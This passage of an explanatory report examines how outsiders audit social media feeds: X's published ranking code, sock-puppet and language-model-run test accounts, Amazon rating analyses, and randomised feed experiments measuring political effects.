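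Platforms publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but the public sees less than the auditor because platforms can remove confidential information from the public version. An auditor may have checked the exact dispersion threshold and found it adequate, while outside researchers can see only that conclusion and can't repeat the check with a different definition of "similar".

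An auditor's opinion also describes a past period. TikTok's parent company built a system that can send updated parameters to its rankers every few minutes, so the ranker may have changed between the auditor's test of a safeguard and the report's publication. The Commission doesn't have to accept the opinion. It can take audit results into account when it supervises a platform, but it can also investigate for itself, as it did with TikTok's feed.

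## X: published code, missing weights and AI-run test accounts

X published much of its ranking code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and again in 2026, although platforms can keep the weights and thresholds they show their auditors confidential. The code shows how X assembles a feed but not which posts a particular person will get, so researchers still test X from the outside, most recently with accounts run by language models.

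### Twitter's code in 2023

The action weights in the scoring formula are different from a model's trained weights, which are the numbers, often many millions, that a neural network learns from data.

When Twitter published two collections of code in March 2023, it withheld its training data, its trained weights and the code that recommends ads. The components X lists in the main collection include one that rates each user's reputation, one that predicts how likely one user is to interact with another, and one that sorts users into communities. Twitter also left out the training code for most of the models that detect rule violations. This omission matters because platforms increasingly push borderline posts down the feed without telling anyone, as Narayanan's analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out.

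*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* reports that the action weights in the code were adjustable settings with a default of zero, so running the formula with those defaults would have given every post a score of zero. Twitter separately published weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author responds to, which makes a reply worth 27 likes. But *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet, which makes a reply worth 54 likes. Twitter may have halved the reply weight between the two reports, since Narayanan noticed that it had already changed the file once.

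Even a known number in the formula can be hard to interpret. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warns that this doesn't mean two to four times as many readers. Suppose the boost doubles a post's score from 0.10 to 0.20. If a post needs 0.25 to appear near the top of a user's feed, the boost has no effect, but if it needs 0.15, the post goes from hidden to visible. Reactions from the people who see it then affect its later scores. Only Twitter could have measured the total effect, by running an A/B test.

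### X's code in 2026

On 10 January 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised that within seven days he would publish all the code that recommends posts and ads, and that he would update it monthly (PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*). The code that followed describes a new ranker called Phoenix, a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that X adapted from its chatbot model Grok-1. X (2026) called the published version "example code" and said it was representative of the internal model, apart from changes that let that model run at scale. The first release contained no trained weights.

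In May, X added a small trained model so that people could run the two main steps, finding candidates and ranking them, on their own computers. The rest of the system was harder to try. Roberg, a developer who examined the release, found that the code referred to more than sixty named constants that X had left out (*xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*). These included the action weights for likes and reports, so a reader could see where the weight of a like entered the formula but not its value.

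Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X filled much of this gap on 13 August, when it added working action weights and more of its filtering code. Copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as a like. Pensler writes in *Auf GitHub* that the release also included the filters for problematic content. An anonymous guide to the code, *What's missing*, lists what X still withheld: Phoenix's live trained weights, the instructions for the AI system that classifies posts, the method for compiling each user's history, and several cutoffs, which X had replaced with the placeholder 9.99.

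| | Twitter, March 2023 | X, May 2026 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that assembles the feed | Many components | Many components, but it didn't compile | Many components, with more of the filters |
| Action weights | In a separate file | Missing | Included |
| Trained ranking model | Missing | Small demonstration model | Live model missing |
| Training data | Missing | Missing | Missing |
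| Other live settings | Mostly missing | Mostly missing | Some cutoffs missing |

The published numbers also go out of date quickly. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a commentator who follows each release, lists five values for the action weight of "not interested" between August and about the end of November, when it went from −43.2 to −55.72. Because a like has a weight of 0.708, a 1 percent chance that a user will press "not interested" now cancels out a 79 percent chance of a like. By the same figures, copying a link is worth about 28 likes, down from 40 in August. An audit that ran throughout the autumn would have tested several versions of the formula.

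X had also written a rule that stops posts that fish for replies from getting credit for predicted replies. Mick thinks the rule is probably in force but can't confirm it, because the public code doesn't include the final switch that turns it on. More generally, readers have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. Musk promised in July to release X's entire codebase after a security review and to let outsiders check that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

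The releases do confirm the weakest of the four claims about feeds, that the feed responds to behaviour, because the model's main input is a user's recent actions. They also help an auditor decide which actions to test. Narayanan found no sign in the 2023 formula that Twitter predicted whether a user would linger on a post, whereas Phoenix does predict this. A sock puppet that only lingers is therefore a more sensible test of X now than in 2023. But neither release shows how strongly the feedback loop reinforces itself, because that depends on the trained model and on how people react.

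### Why a learned model has no short list of parameters

X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from its ranker. A hand-engineered feature is a quantity that an engineer chose to calculate, such as the reputation score in the 2023 system. A company can list such features and state how much each one counts. Phoenix instead receives a record of the posts a user saw, who wrote them and what the user did, and training determines how the model uses that record.

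The search for candidate posts shows why the results are hard to list. To compare a user's list of numbers with a post's, Phoenix multiplies them position by position and adds up the products. With lists of only two numbers, a user at (0.6, 0.8) and a post at (0.8, 0.6) have a match of

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

Rotating every user and every post by a quarter turn moves the user to (−0.8, 0.6) and the post to (−0.6, 0.8), and the match is still 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The system recommends exactly the same posts, even though the numbers for every user and post have changed. The first number therefore can't have a fixed meaning such as "interest in football". The match depends only on how the two lists compare as a whole, and each list has 256 numbers in the small model that X released.

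That small model comes in an archive of about 3 gigabytes, enough for 750 million numbers at four bytes each. A standard transformer of its size needs fewer than 2 million, so most of the archive probably consists of numbers learned for particular users, authors and posts. The live model is larger. "We use your engagement history" is a true summary of it, and a short description under Article 27 could probably convey little more.

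The list of action weights is still short enough to publish, but the weights only partly determine a post's score. In the earlier example, post A's score depends as much on its 10 percent chance of a like, which the trained model estimates, as on the weight of a like. Narayanan argues that the data matter much more than the code. Models trained on the same data by different methods generally behave more alike than models trained by the same method on different data. Companies have a good reason to withhold the data and the trained models, since both could expose what individual users did.

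X's releases don't let researchers query the live model, but X could offer that access without handing the model over. Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates, so an auditor could submit an invented history, change one item in it and see how a single post's score changes. Black-box auditors can't rewind an account's history this way. The auditor could also add simulated reactions to the history and query the model again, following an exposure loop for many rounds while holding the model fixed.

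### Testing audit methods on a known ranker

A researcher who knows exactly how a ranker works can also audit it as an outsider would and check whether the audit's result is correct. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) did this with a ranker they built to resemble Twitter's.

Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the tweets they saw (16.7 million appearances) and their reactions, including 91,129 likes and 20,724 retweets. The researchers used these records to train models that predict likes and retweets, then simulated the timelines of 6,363 real French accounts with an interest in politics over 15 days in March 2023. For each account, they built two timelines from recent tweets by the accounts it followed, one ranked by the combined predicted chance of a like or retweet and the other with the newest tweets first.

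The researchers then varied how many accounts a sock puppet follows and how many tweets it reads per session, two choices that auditors often make arbitrarily.

| Measured difference between the two timelines | With an unrealistic puppet | With realistic behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| How much older the typical tweet is in the engagement timeline | 2.0 hours (follows 10–100 accounts) | 3.7 hours |
| How much less varied the authors are in the engagement timeline | 40% (reads 10 tweets) | 30% |

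A puppet that follows few accounts gives the ranker little to choose from, so the audit understates how much older the tweets are. One earlier audit of Twitter used accounts that followed 55 to 59 others, while three-quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150. By contrast, a puppet that reads only the top ten tweets exaggerates the loss of variety.

The choice of which users to average over had an even larger effect. The ranker had no political preference built in, but across all users, the engagement timelines showed tweets by far-right members of parliament 70 percent more often than the chronological ones, which looks like a bias towards the right. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti grouped users by political leaning, most saw more of the politicians they agreed with. Far-left users saw 42 percent more tweets from communist politicians and 31 percent fewer from the centrist governing party.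 They also saw more from some far-right politicians, apparently because both groups are hostile to elites.

Even the direction of an effect could depend on the measure. The engagement timelines showed tweets by politicians from the far-left party LFI to 10 percent fewer far-left users than the chronological ones did. But they showed 34 percent more of these tweets in total, because the users who saw any saw many more of them.

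These results show which designs can mislead an auditor, but not how much they would do so on X. The simulated timelines contained only tweets from followed accounts, and the ranker gave likes and retweets equal weight. The researchers also treated each timeline as independent of the previous one, so their simulation can't show whether an audit would detect an exposure loop. A version with X's live model could test both questions.

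### The same behaviour at a different age

On the real X, the ranker receives many inputs together, so their effects are hard to separate. If a 55-year-old gets more political posts than a 25-year-old, X may be treating the two ages differently, or the older user may read more about politics. Scripted sock puppets often have the same problem, because researchers give the "older" account behaviour typical of older users as well as an earlier birth date.

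Morosini and colleagues separated the two with the 14 fixed personas described earlier. They based details such as age, race and education on US census data, and political views on the Pew Research Center's survey-based groups. For every post, the language model GPT-4o received the persona and the post's text and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

The researchers planned 80 accounts for each persona, or 1,120 in all. They randomly divided each set of 80 into four groups of 20. The profiles in one group matched the persona, and those in each of the others had a different age, gender or location. The language model received the same instructions for all four groups, so an account whose profile gave its age as 55 could still behave like the 25-year-old in its persona.

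The accounts explicitly declared only their age, through the birth date that X requires. They signalled gender through a display name and location through their internet address, but the researchers couldn't check whether X infers either trait. If changing the name has no effect, X may ignore gender or may never have inferred it.

The test ran for 24 days from election day, 5 November 2024. Each account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half in the personalised For You feed and half in the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Many accounts failed X's verification checks, so only 826 of the 1,120 ever ran, for an average of 13 days each. Together they saw more than 200,000 posts.

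The effect of an attribute for one persona is the difference Δ defined earlier. Y is now the "lift", which is the share of a given kind of post in For You minus its share in Following. The next table shows why the behaviour has to stay fixed, using invented figures for the lift in political posts, in percentage points.

| | Profile gives age 25 | Profile gives age 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves like the 25-year-old | 5 | 6 |
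| Behaves like the 55-year-old | 11 | 12 |

An ordinary comparison of a younger and an older user gives a difference of 12 − 5 = 7 points. Stated age accounts for 1 point, the difference within either row, and behaviour accounts for the other 6.

### What the For You feed added

Morosini and colleagues compared the Following and For You feeds before turning to age, gender and location. The table gives each kind of post's share of the Following feed and the relative change in that share in For You.

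| Kind of post | Share of Following | Change, all accounts | Change, left-leaning personas | Change, right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |

Toxic posts had the largest relative change, but they were rare to begin with, so their share rose only from 3.9 to about 5.4 percent. The share of political posts rose by more than 5 percentage points. The small drops in left-leaning posts, both overall and for left-leaning personas, could be due to chance, as could the drop in toxic posts for right-leaning personas.

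These results pass one of the checks that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recommend, which is to divide users by politics. In their simulation, most of the right's apparent advantage disappeared after this step. On X, right-leaning posts gained among personas on both sides, so giving people what they agree with can't explain the result. It still doesn't prove that X's ranker favours the right. For You draws on posts from the whole platform while Following is limited to accounts the user chose, and right-leaning posts may have been unusually plentiful or popular just after Donald Trump's victory.

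### Averages that hide differences between personas

Averaged over all personas, changing an account's age, gender or location made little difference to the lift. Two of the 18 estimates, which covered three attributes and six kinds of post (the sixth was posts by widely followed authors), were statistically significant. A higher age raised the lift in toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the lift in polarising posts by 1.6 points. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 18, and neither of these two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

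An average near zero can mean that X ignores an attribute or that the attribute's effects cancel out. If an older age raises the share of left-leaning posts by 3 points for half the personas and lowers it by 3 points for the rest, the average is zero even though every persona is affected. Morosini and colleagues therefore estimated each persona's effects separately. Of the 14 × 3 × 6 = 252 estimates, 26 were significant, about twice the roughly 13 expected by chance. They also tested whether all the persona-level effects could be zero for each kind of post, and rejected this for all six. The differences were clearest for left-leaning posts, where seven persona-level effects were significant but none of the three averages was.

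This is reasonable evidence that X reacts to at least some of these signals, and that the reaction depends on the rest of the account. The evidence about any particular persona is weaker. Failed registrations left each group with about 15 accounts instead of 20, and joint tests on groups this small can give too many false positives. The researchers controlled location only by state, and one persona's location "change" was from California to California, so there was almost no difference to detect. They call the persona-level analysis exploratory.

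The possibility that opposite effects cancel out matters more to regulators than any single estimate, because an audit that reports only averages could clear a platform that treats older conservatives and older progressives in opposite ways.

### What these accounts can't measure

Two accounts that follow the same rule of behaviour can still act differently, because X may show them different posts. If the account with the earlier birth date gets two extra political posts on the first day and the language model likes one of them, the next day's feed reflects that like as well as the birth date, and the two accounts' histories continue to diverge. The measured effect therefore combines X's direct response to age with whatever the feedback loop adds. The design can't separate the two, because nobody can make X show both accounts the same posts.

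The comparison isolates the effect of an attribute, so it provides little evidence about whether the feed reinforces itself. The closest evidence is how the results changed over time. On the first day, For You contained 48 percent more polarising posts than Following and 30 percent more right-leaning ones. Over the whole period, the figures were 32 and 23 percent. Most of the decline came within the first week, and the figures for political and toxic posts barely changed. A runaway loop should have raised these figures, but a loop could still have developed around narrower topics that the researchers didn't measure, such as a particular candidate or conspiracy theory.

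The language model also behaved unlike most people. It was instructed to react to at least one post in five, and it reacted to about 63 percent, mostly by opening the replies. It liked 5.8 percent of posts, about ten times the rate among the volunteers in the French study (roughly one tweet in 180). Morosini and colleagues argue that the model only has to behave consistently, because a bias that affects all of a persona's accounts equally cancels out when they subtract one group from another. This argument holds better for the estimates for age, gender and location than for the comparison of feeds, where unusual behaviour could change how much X promotes each kind of post.

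How long an account paused on a post depended on how quickly GPT-4o replied, not on the persona's interest. If X's ranker learns from pauses, as Phoenix appears to, such an account sends it misleading signals about every post.

GPT-4o considered each post without any memory of the previous ones, which kept its behaviour constant. The AI-run accounts therefore can't show a shift in preferences, just as scripted accounts can't. Detecting one requires real people, as in the later experiments on X users. The results also come only from new accounts in an election month, and X has since switched to the Phoenix ranker, so the 2024 figures probably describe a system it no longer uses.

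Other researchers are trying to make AI-run accounts work on any app. *AuditAgent* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that learns to tap, search and scroll from a person's demonstration, so a small change in an app's layout shouldn't break it as it would a script. A language model then plays a user with chosen interests. The tool reports a "filter bubble" if

(items on the topic afterwards − items on the topic before) ÷ items monitored > threshold

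Su and colleagues don't report any audits that use the formula, or say how high the threshold should be. The formula also relies on a single before-and-after comparison, which can't establish an exposure loop. With a threshold of 5 percent, it would flag even the ranker in the 60/40 example that moves the favoured topic from 50 to 60 percent of the feed and then stops.

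## Measuring change in real users: Amazon ratings and feed experiments

Outsiders have studied whether a feed changes its users by searching old records of real people's behaviour for signs of change, and by giving people different feeds and comparing the people afterwards.

### An effort score built from ratings

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) examined 20 years of Amazon book ratings for signs that the site's recommender had made it harder for customers to change their preferences. Amazon could have a commercial motive for this, because customers whose tastes stay the same are easier to predict. Simulated rankers can benefit from predictable users in a similar way.

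Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) proposed the measure, Barrier-to-Exit, in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* as a rough estimate of how much effort a user needs to make before a recommender detects that their preferences have changed. They applied it to MovieLens, a non-commercial site where people rate films to get recommendations.

For Amazon, Rystrøm first calculated a score for each reader, book category and period:

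category score = sum over all books rated of (relevance to the category × stars)

Relevance runs from 0 to 1 and depends on which categories tend to occur together. A five-star rating for a book with a relevance of 0.8 to thrillers adds 4 to the reader's thriller score.

The reader's normal range is the average of their recent scores, plus or minus two standard deviations. A reader counts as having changed preferences when their score rises above this range and later falls below it. Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the in-range scores between these two points. If a thriller score goes above the range, then is 3, 4 and 2 before dropping below it, the barrier is 9. A higher barrier is supposed to mean that the reader had to send more signals before the change registered.

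The data contained about 51 million ratings by about 15 million people between 1998 and 2018. Only about 50,000 of those people, or one in 300, had rated more than 20 books and changed preferences in this sense. Rystrøm fitted the following model to their barriers:

log(barrier) = constant + 0.018 × years since 1998 + 0.613 × log(activity) + reader effect + category effect

Activity is the number of ratings the reader made during the change. The barrier is a sum, so people who rate more books tend to have higher barriers, and the model has to account for this. With activity held constant, the barrier grew by 1.8 percent a year, or about 43 percent over 20 years (1.018²⁰ ≈ 1.43).

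### Why ratings are a weak proxy

The calculation doesn't include what Amazon recommended, so the growth could come from anything that changed how people rate books. For example, if everybody's ratings rose by a quarter, a reader who used to give 4 stars would now give 5. Scores and normal ranges would rise together, the same readers would count as having changed, and every barrier would be 25 percent higher, even if the recommender stayed the same.

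Ratings are also a small part of what Amazon's ranker learns from, and it probably learns more from purchases and browsing. People rate books on Amazon largely to advise other shoppers, whereas on MovieLens ratings are the main input to the recommender. An Amazon reader who moves from thrillers to cookery might buy ten cookbooks, rate none of them, and still get cookery recommendations within a day. The average reader in Rystrøm's filtered data had made 43 ratings, compared with about 740 for the average MovieLens user.

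The measure excludes the people who would matter most if a recommender were manipulating its users. If a recommender kept someone permanently attached to thrillers, their score would never fall below the normal range, so they would have no barrier. Someone who switched abruptly would have no barrier either, because they would have no scores in between.

Rystrøm acknowledges most of these problems and concludes that the study provides no "smoking gun" for preference manipulation. The upward trend needs an explanation, but the data can't show whether the recommender contributed to it. To test that, researchers have to give similar people different recommendations.

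### A slanted feed for 23 minutes

Liu and colleagues did this on a website they built to resemble YouTube, using real videos and real YouTube recommendations. They recruited 8,883 people in the United States for four experiments between 2021 and 2024.

In three of the experiments, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage and returned about a week later to watch videos on the same subject. After an opening video, they chose up to four more, each time from a list of four. Some participants got slanted lists, in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched, while others got balanced lists, with two videos from each side. The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered the policy questions again right afterwards.

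The researchers converted the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The experiments could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04, but most of the differences between slanted and balanced lists were not statistically significant. The two exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage, in which slanted lists made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05.

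The opening video had a clearer effect. Among moderates with slanted lists, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. The survey could therefore detect persuasion.

The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea more directly, with about 1,000 participants who could not choose their videos. Some watched a series on the minimum wage that became steadily more extreme, and others watched one that stayed at the same level of extremity. The rise in extremity made no detectable difference to participants' views.

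In the first three experiments, slanted and balanced lists led to only slightly different viewing. A slanted list favours the side of the latest video, which may differ from that of the opening one. Somebody who picks at random therefore has a 75 percent chance of choosing a video on the opening video's side at the first choice, then 62.5, 56 and 53 percent. The average is 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for balanced lists, a difference of about half a video over four choices. Participants' actual choices shifted by 12 percentage points among conservatives and 6 among liberals, or about half a video and a quarter of a video. It would be surprising if so small a difference had changed many people's views on gun control.

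Liu and colleagues could reply that 23 minutes is long for an experiment of this kind. They reviewed ten years of persuasion experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, yet many of those studies reported strong effects. Their results count against the popular claim that recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people, but provide much less evidence about slow change.

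### From one session to a year

Suppose that one session with a slanted feed moves a person's score by 0.002, a tenth of the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect. If a share r of any earlier change survives until the next day, the total after n daily sessions is

0.002 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

or simply 0.002 × n if nothing fades.

| Share surviving to the next day | After 1 session | After 30 days | After a year |
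|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

The same undetectable effect could stay trivial or eventually move someone across most of the scale. An experiment with one session and a survey immediately afterwards can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure how much of the change lasts.

Enlarging the sample is impractical because the number of participants required grows with the square of the precision. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes 100 times as many people, about 250,000 instead of 2,500, and Liu and colleagues had difficulty recruiting even the samples they used. Longer experiments are more promising because they give a small effect time to accumulate.

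An average change of 0.002 could also mean that the slanted lists moved 1 percent of participants by 0.2 and had no effect on the rest. The researchers say they can't rule out such a vulnerable minority.

Their website also didn't personalise recommendations. The lists depended only on the latest video and the assigned rule. The experiments therefore tested the effect of one-sided recommendations, but not the part of an exposure loop in which a ranker adapts to one person over time.

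### Reordering X inside the browser

X already personalised people's feeds, and researchers found a way to change those feeds without the company's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in detail.

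Participants installed a browser extension, a small program that can alter web pages as they load. When they opened their For You feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server. There, a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. They made up about 11 percent of the posts participants saw before the intervention.

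For the first three days, the extension left the feed's order unchanged. For the next seven, it either moved hostile posts far down the feed or added more of them, while control groups kept X's order. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100, in short surveys inside the feed and in a longer one the day after the experiment. The table compares each treated group with its own control group.

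| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth, measured in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth, measured the day after | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger (0–100), measured in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Piccardi and colleagues liken the change in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. Each next-day estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 4.1 points for the group with fewer hostile posts and −4.8 to −0.2 for the group with more. Together the estimates are much stronger evidence, because they come from separate groups and point in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. If the order of posts had no effect, results at least this strong in both predicted directions would occur by chance about 3 times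 in 10,000.

The participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74 percent reported no noticeable change in their experience on X. How long the effect lasted is unknown. The differences in anger and sadness had disappeared by the next-day survey, and the researchers did not measure warmth again after that.

The experiment shows that the order of a feed can change how people feel about their political opponents. To meet the definition of manipulation, X must also profit from the change, and the experiment provides no clear evidence that it does. The treated groups did not differ significantly from the controls in time spent, likes or reposts, but the experiment was too small to rule out differences that would matter to a platform. For example, participants who saw more hostile posts liked 5.5 percent of posts, against 4.5 percent in their control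 group, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What an extension lets an outsider randomise

A browser extension can change a feed after the platform sends it and before the user sees it. Researchers can use one to move, hide or insert posts for a random half of participants, and to record everything the platform sends, including the items people scroll past. Random assignment also spreads members of any of the platform's hidden test groups evenly, on average, between treated participants and controls.

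Yu and colleagues' extension played news videos in the background to change the input to YouTube's ranker rather than its output. They analyzed data from the 1,188 participants who used YouTube enough to be included.

The researchers then estimated how recommendations and viewing affected each other in real people. When the news share of a person's recommendations rose by one percentage point, the news share of their viewing rose by 0.16 points. A one-point rise in the news share of viewing raised the news share of the next day's recommendations by only 0.02 points. An extra point of recommended news would therefore add only about 0.003 points (0.16 × 0.02) to later recommendations after one trip around the loop. That figure would have to be at least 1 for the increases to keep adding up without limit.

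This estimate understates the full feedback loop because it counts only short-term effects. In the week after the background videos stopped, news still made up 19 percent of these users' recommendations, compared with 8 percent before the experiment. YouTube's ranker evidently responded to viewing from more than one day earlier. The loop may also be weaker for news than for other topics, since most people come to YouTube for other things.

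A browser extension can't retrain the ranker or search the platform's whole catalogue, so when Piccardi and colleagues wanted extra hostile posts, they had to take them from other participants' feeds. They could study only people who used X in a desktop browser, and they admitted only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5 percent political. X's ranker also keeps adjusting to participants' behavior during the experiment. If participants never see hostile posts, they can't like any, and X may start to send fewer. The measured effect would then include X's adjustment as well as the researchers' reordering.

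### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Outsiders can also randomly assign users to settings that a platform already offers. In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, 76 percent had been using For You beforehand and the rest Following, so the assignment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

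The table shows the share of people with each outcome, first among those who kept their old feed and then among those the researchers switched to a different one.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% → 25% | 23% → 22% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment (Ukraine's president) | 33% → 41% | 41% → 40% |
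| Follows at least one conservative account | 8% → 12% | 10% → 10% |

The account figures come from participants who shared their X usernames, roughly half of the total. All three differences in the "switched on" column are statistically significant, and none in the "switched off" column are.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off changed the index by 0.02, with a range of about −0.03 to 0.06 implied by the reported significance level. A full reversal would be −0.12, well outside that range. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that the team had expected some effect but not such a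 one-sided one.

The content of the recorded feeds is a likely reason for the direction of the shift. Conservative posts made up 17 percent of For You and 15 percent of Following, while posts from news organisations made up 11 percent of For You and 27 percent of Following. Opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents.

Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had no detectable effect on party loyalty or hostility towards the other party. This doesn't contradict the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, because that experiment directly changed exposure to hostile posts, while Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds that differed in many ways and could both contain such posts.

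### Follows that outlive the ranking

The one-sided result suggests that feedback can continue without the ranker. For You shows a user posts by an activist they don't follow, and the user follows the activist. The activist's posts then appear in the user's Following feed as well, and they keep appearing there after the algorithm is switched off because the user still follows the activist.

Suppose a user follows 100 accounts, 15 of them conservative, and all accounts post equally often. After some weeks on the ranked For You feed, the user has followed 12 more conservative accounts. If they return to the chronological feed, conservative accounts will supply 27 of every 112 posts, or 24 percent instead of 15. That share will stay the same until the user follows or unfollows somebody.

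Gauthier and colleagues found evidence for each step. People they switched to For You became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. At the end of the experiment, the researchers used an extension to record what these people would have seen in Following. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on Following, a relative increase of 60 percent. No such difference existed before the experiment. People the researchers took off For You didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

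The size of this effect is uncertain because only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, and most of them had started on For You. The plausible range for the 9-point increase is 2.6 to 15.5 points. The larger values are hard to reconcile with the data on follows. The share of people following at least one conservative account rose by about 4 percentage points, so these new followers could have raised the average by only about 4 points, even if their feeds had become entirely conservative. Any increase beyond that would have to come from people who already followed conservatives and added more, from differences between the two samples, or from chance.

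The experiment also didn't follow anyone through seven weeks with the algorithm on and then several more with it off. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence by combining results from people who started on Following with results from people who started on For You. The two groups had chosen different feeds themselves, so they may react differently to a change. The results held when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that traits such as a desire for control could still contribute. Opinions might also persist because people remember what they read, whether or not they keep following the accounts.

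A further experiment could test the role of follows directly. After seven weeks on the For You feed, all participants would return to the Following feed, and a browser extension would hide posts from newly followed accounts for a randomly chosen half of them. If the opinions faded only in that half, the new follows were sustaining them.

Until somebody runs that test, the follow route is a plausible explanation with only partial evidence. It would explain why two earlier experiments had different results. In 2020, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no detectable change in political attitudes. An earlier experiment in which people left Facebook did reduce polarisation. A chronological feed still shows posts from followed accounts, which people stop seeing when they leave the platform.

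It also complicates using a chronological feed as a neutral baseline. Morosini and colleagues measured what X's For You feed added by subtracting each account's Following feed. But a real user's Following feed may already contain accounts they found through For You years ago, in which case the subtraction would miss part of the ranker's influence. Replayed viewing histories on YouTube have a similar problem, since they can include the effects of earlier recommendations.

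### Changed opinions and changed wants

Most of these experiments measured attitudes, such as opinions on gun control or warmth towards Republicans. These can change independently of what people want to watch or read. Someone might come to want an hour of political videos a day without changing their views, or change their mind about the war in Ukraine without wanting to read more about it. Attitude surveys alone therefore can't show whether people's preferences for content have shifted.

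Choices are closer to preferences if researchers account for what was on offer. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, slanted lists changed what people watched by 6 to 12 percentage points. Picking at random from the same lists would have produced a change of about 12 points, so the content of the lists alone can explain the result. People preferred their own side, choosing its videos 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict, but they did so with both slanted and balanced lists.

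The data from Yu and colleagues allow a similar check. In the group with background videos, news made up 7.9 percent of recommendations and 4.5 percent of viewing before the experiment, a viewing-to-recommendation ratio of 0.57. In the week after those videos stopped, the figures were 19.0 and 8.7 percent, a ratio of 0.46. People watched more news, but not in proportion to the extra recommendations. A stronger taste for news should have raised the ratio, unless the additional recommendations suited them less well. Offering everybody the same randomly chosen videos before and after would be a better test than either check.

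Follows, like clicks, depend on what people are shown as well as what they want. The people Gauthier and colleagues moved to the For You feed may have followed a larger number of conservative activists because they now wanted such posts, or because they came across accounts they would have liked all along. Showing both groups the same list of unfamiliar accounts at the end of the experiment would help separate these explanations.

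None of the experiments established whether participants would have agreed to the change or endorsed it afterwards. Turning on X's algorithm raised engagement and shifted opinions, but the shift may have been a by-product of more entertaining posts. To call the shift manipulation, researchers would have to show that it contributed to the extra engagement and that users didn't want it.

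## What mathematical tests and cryptographic proofs can certify

Experiments on real users give estimates with wide ranges, which are hard to turn into a yes-or-no decision about a platform. To make that decision, a regulator needs a certificate, which is a statement with a defined scope and error rate that an auditor can sign. The annual audit opinions issued under EU law have no error rate. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to produce such certificates.

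### Testing whether two feeds differ

*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) describes a test of whether a ranker complies with rules against treating two kinds of user differently. For example, a rule might require that medical advice about COVID-19 doesn't depend on a user's politics. The auditor invents two users who differ only in their politics, gets a feed for each, and checks whether the feeds differ by more than chance would explain.

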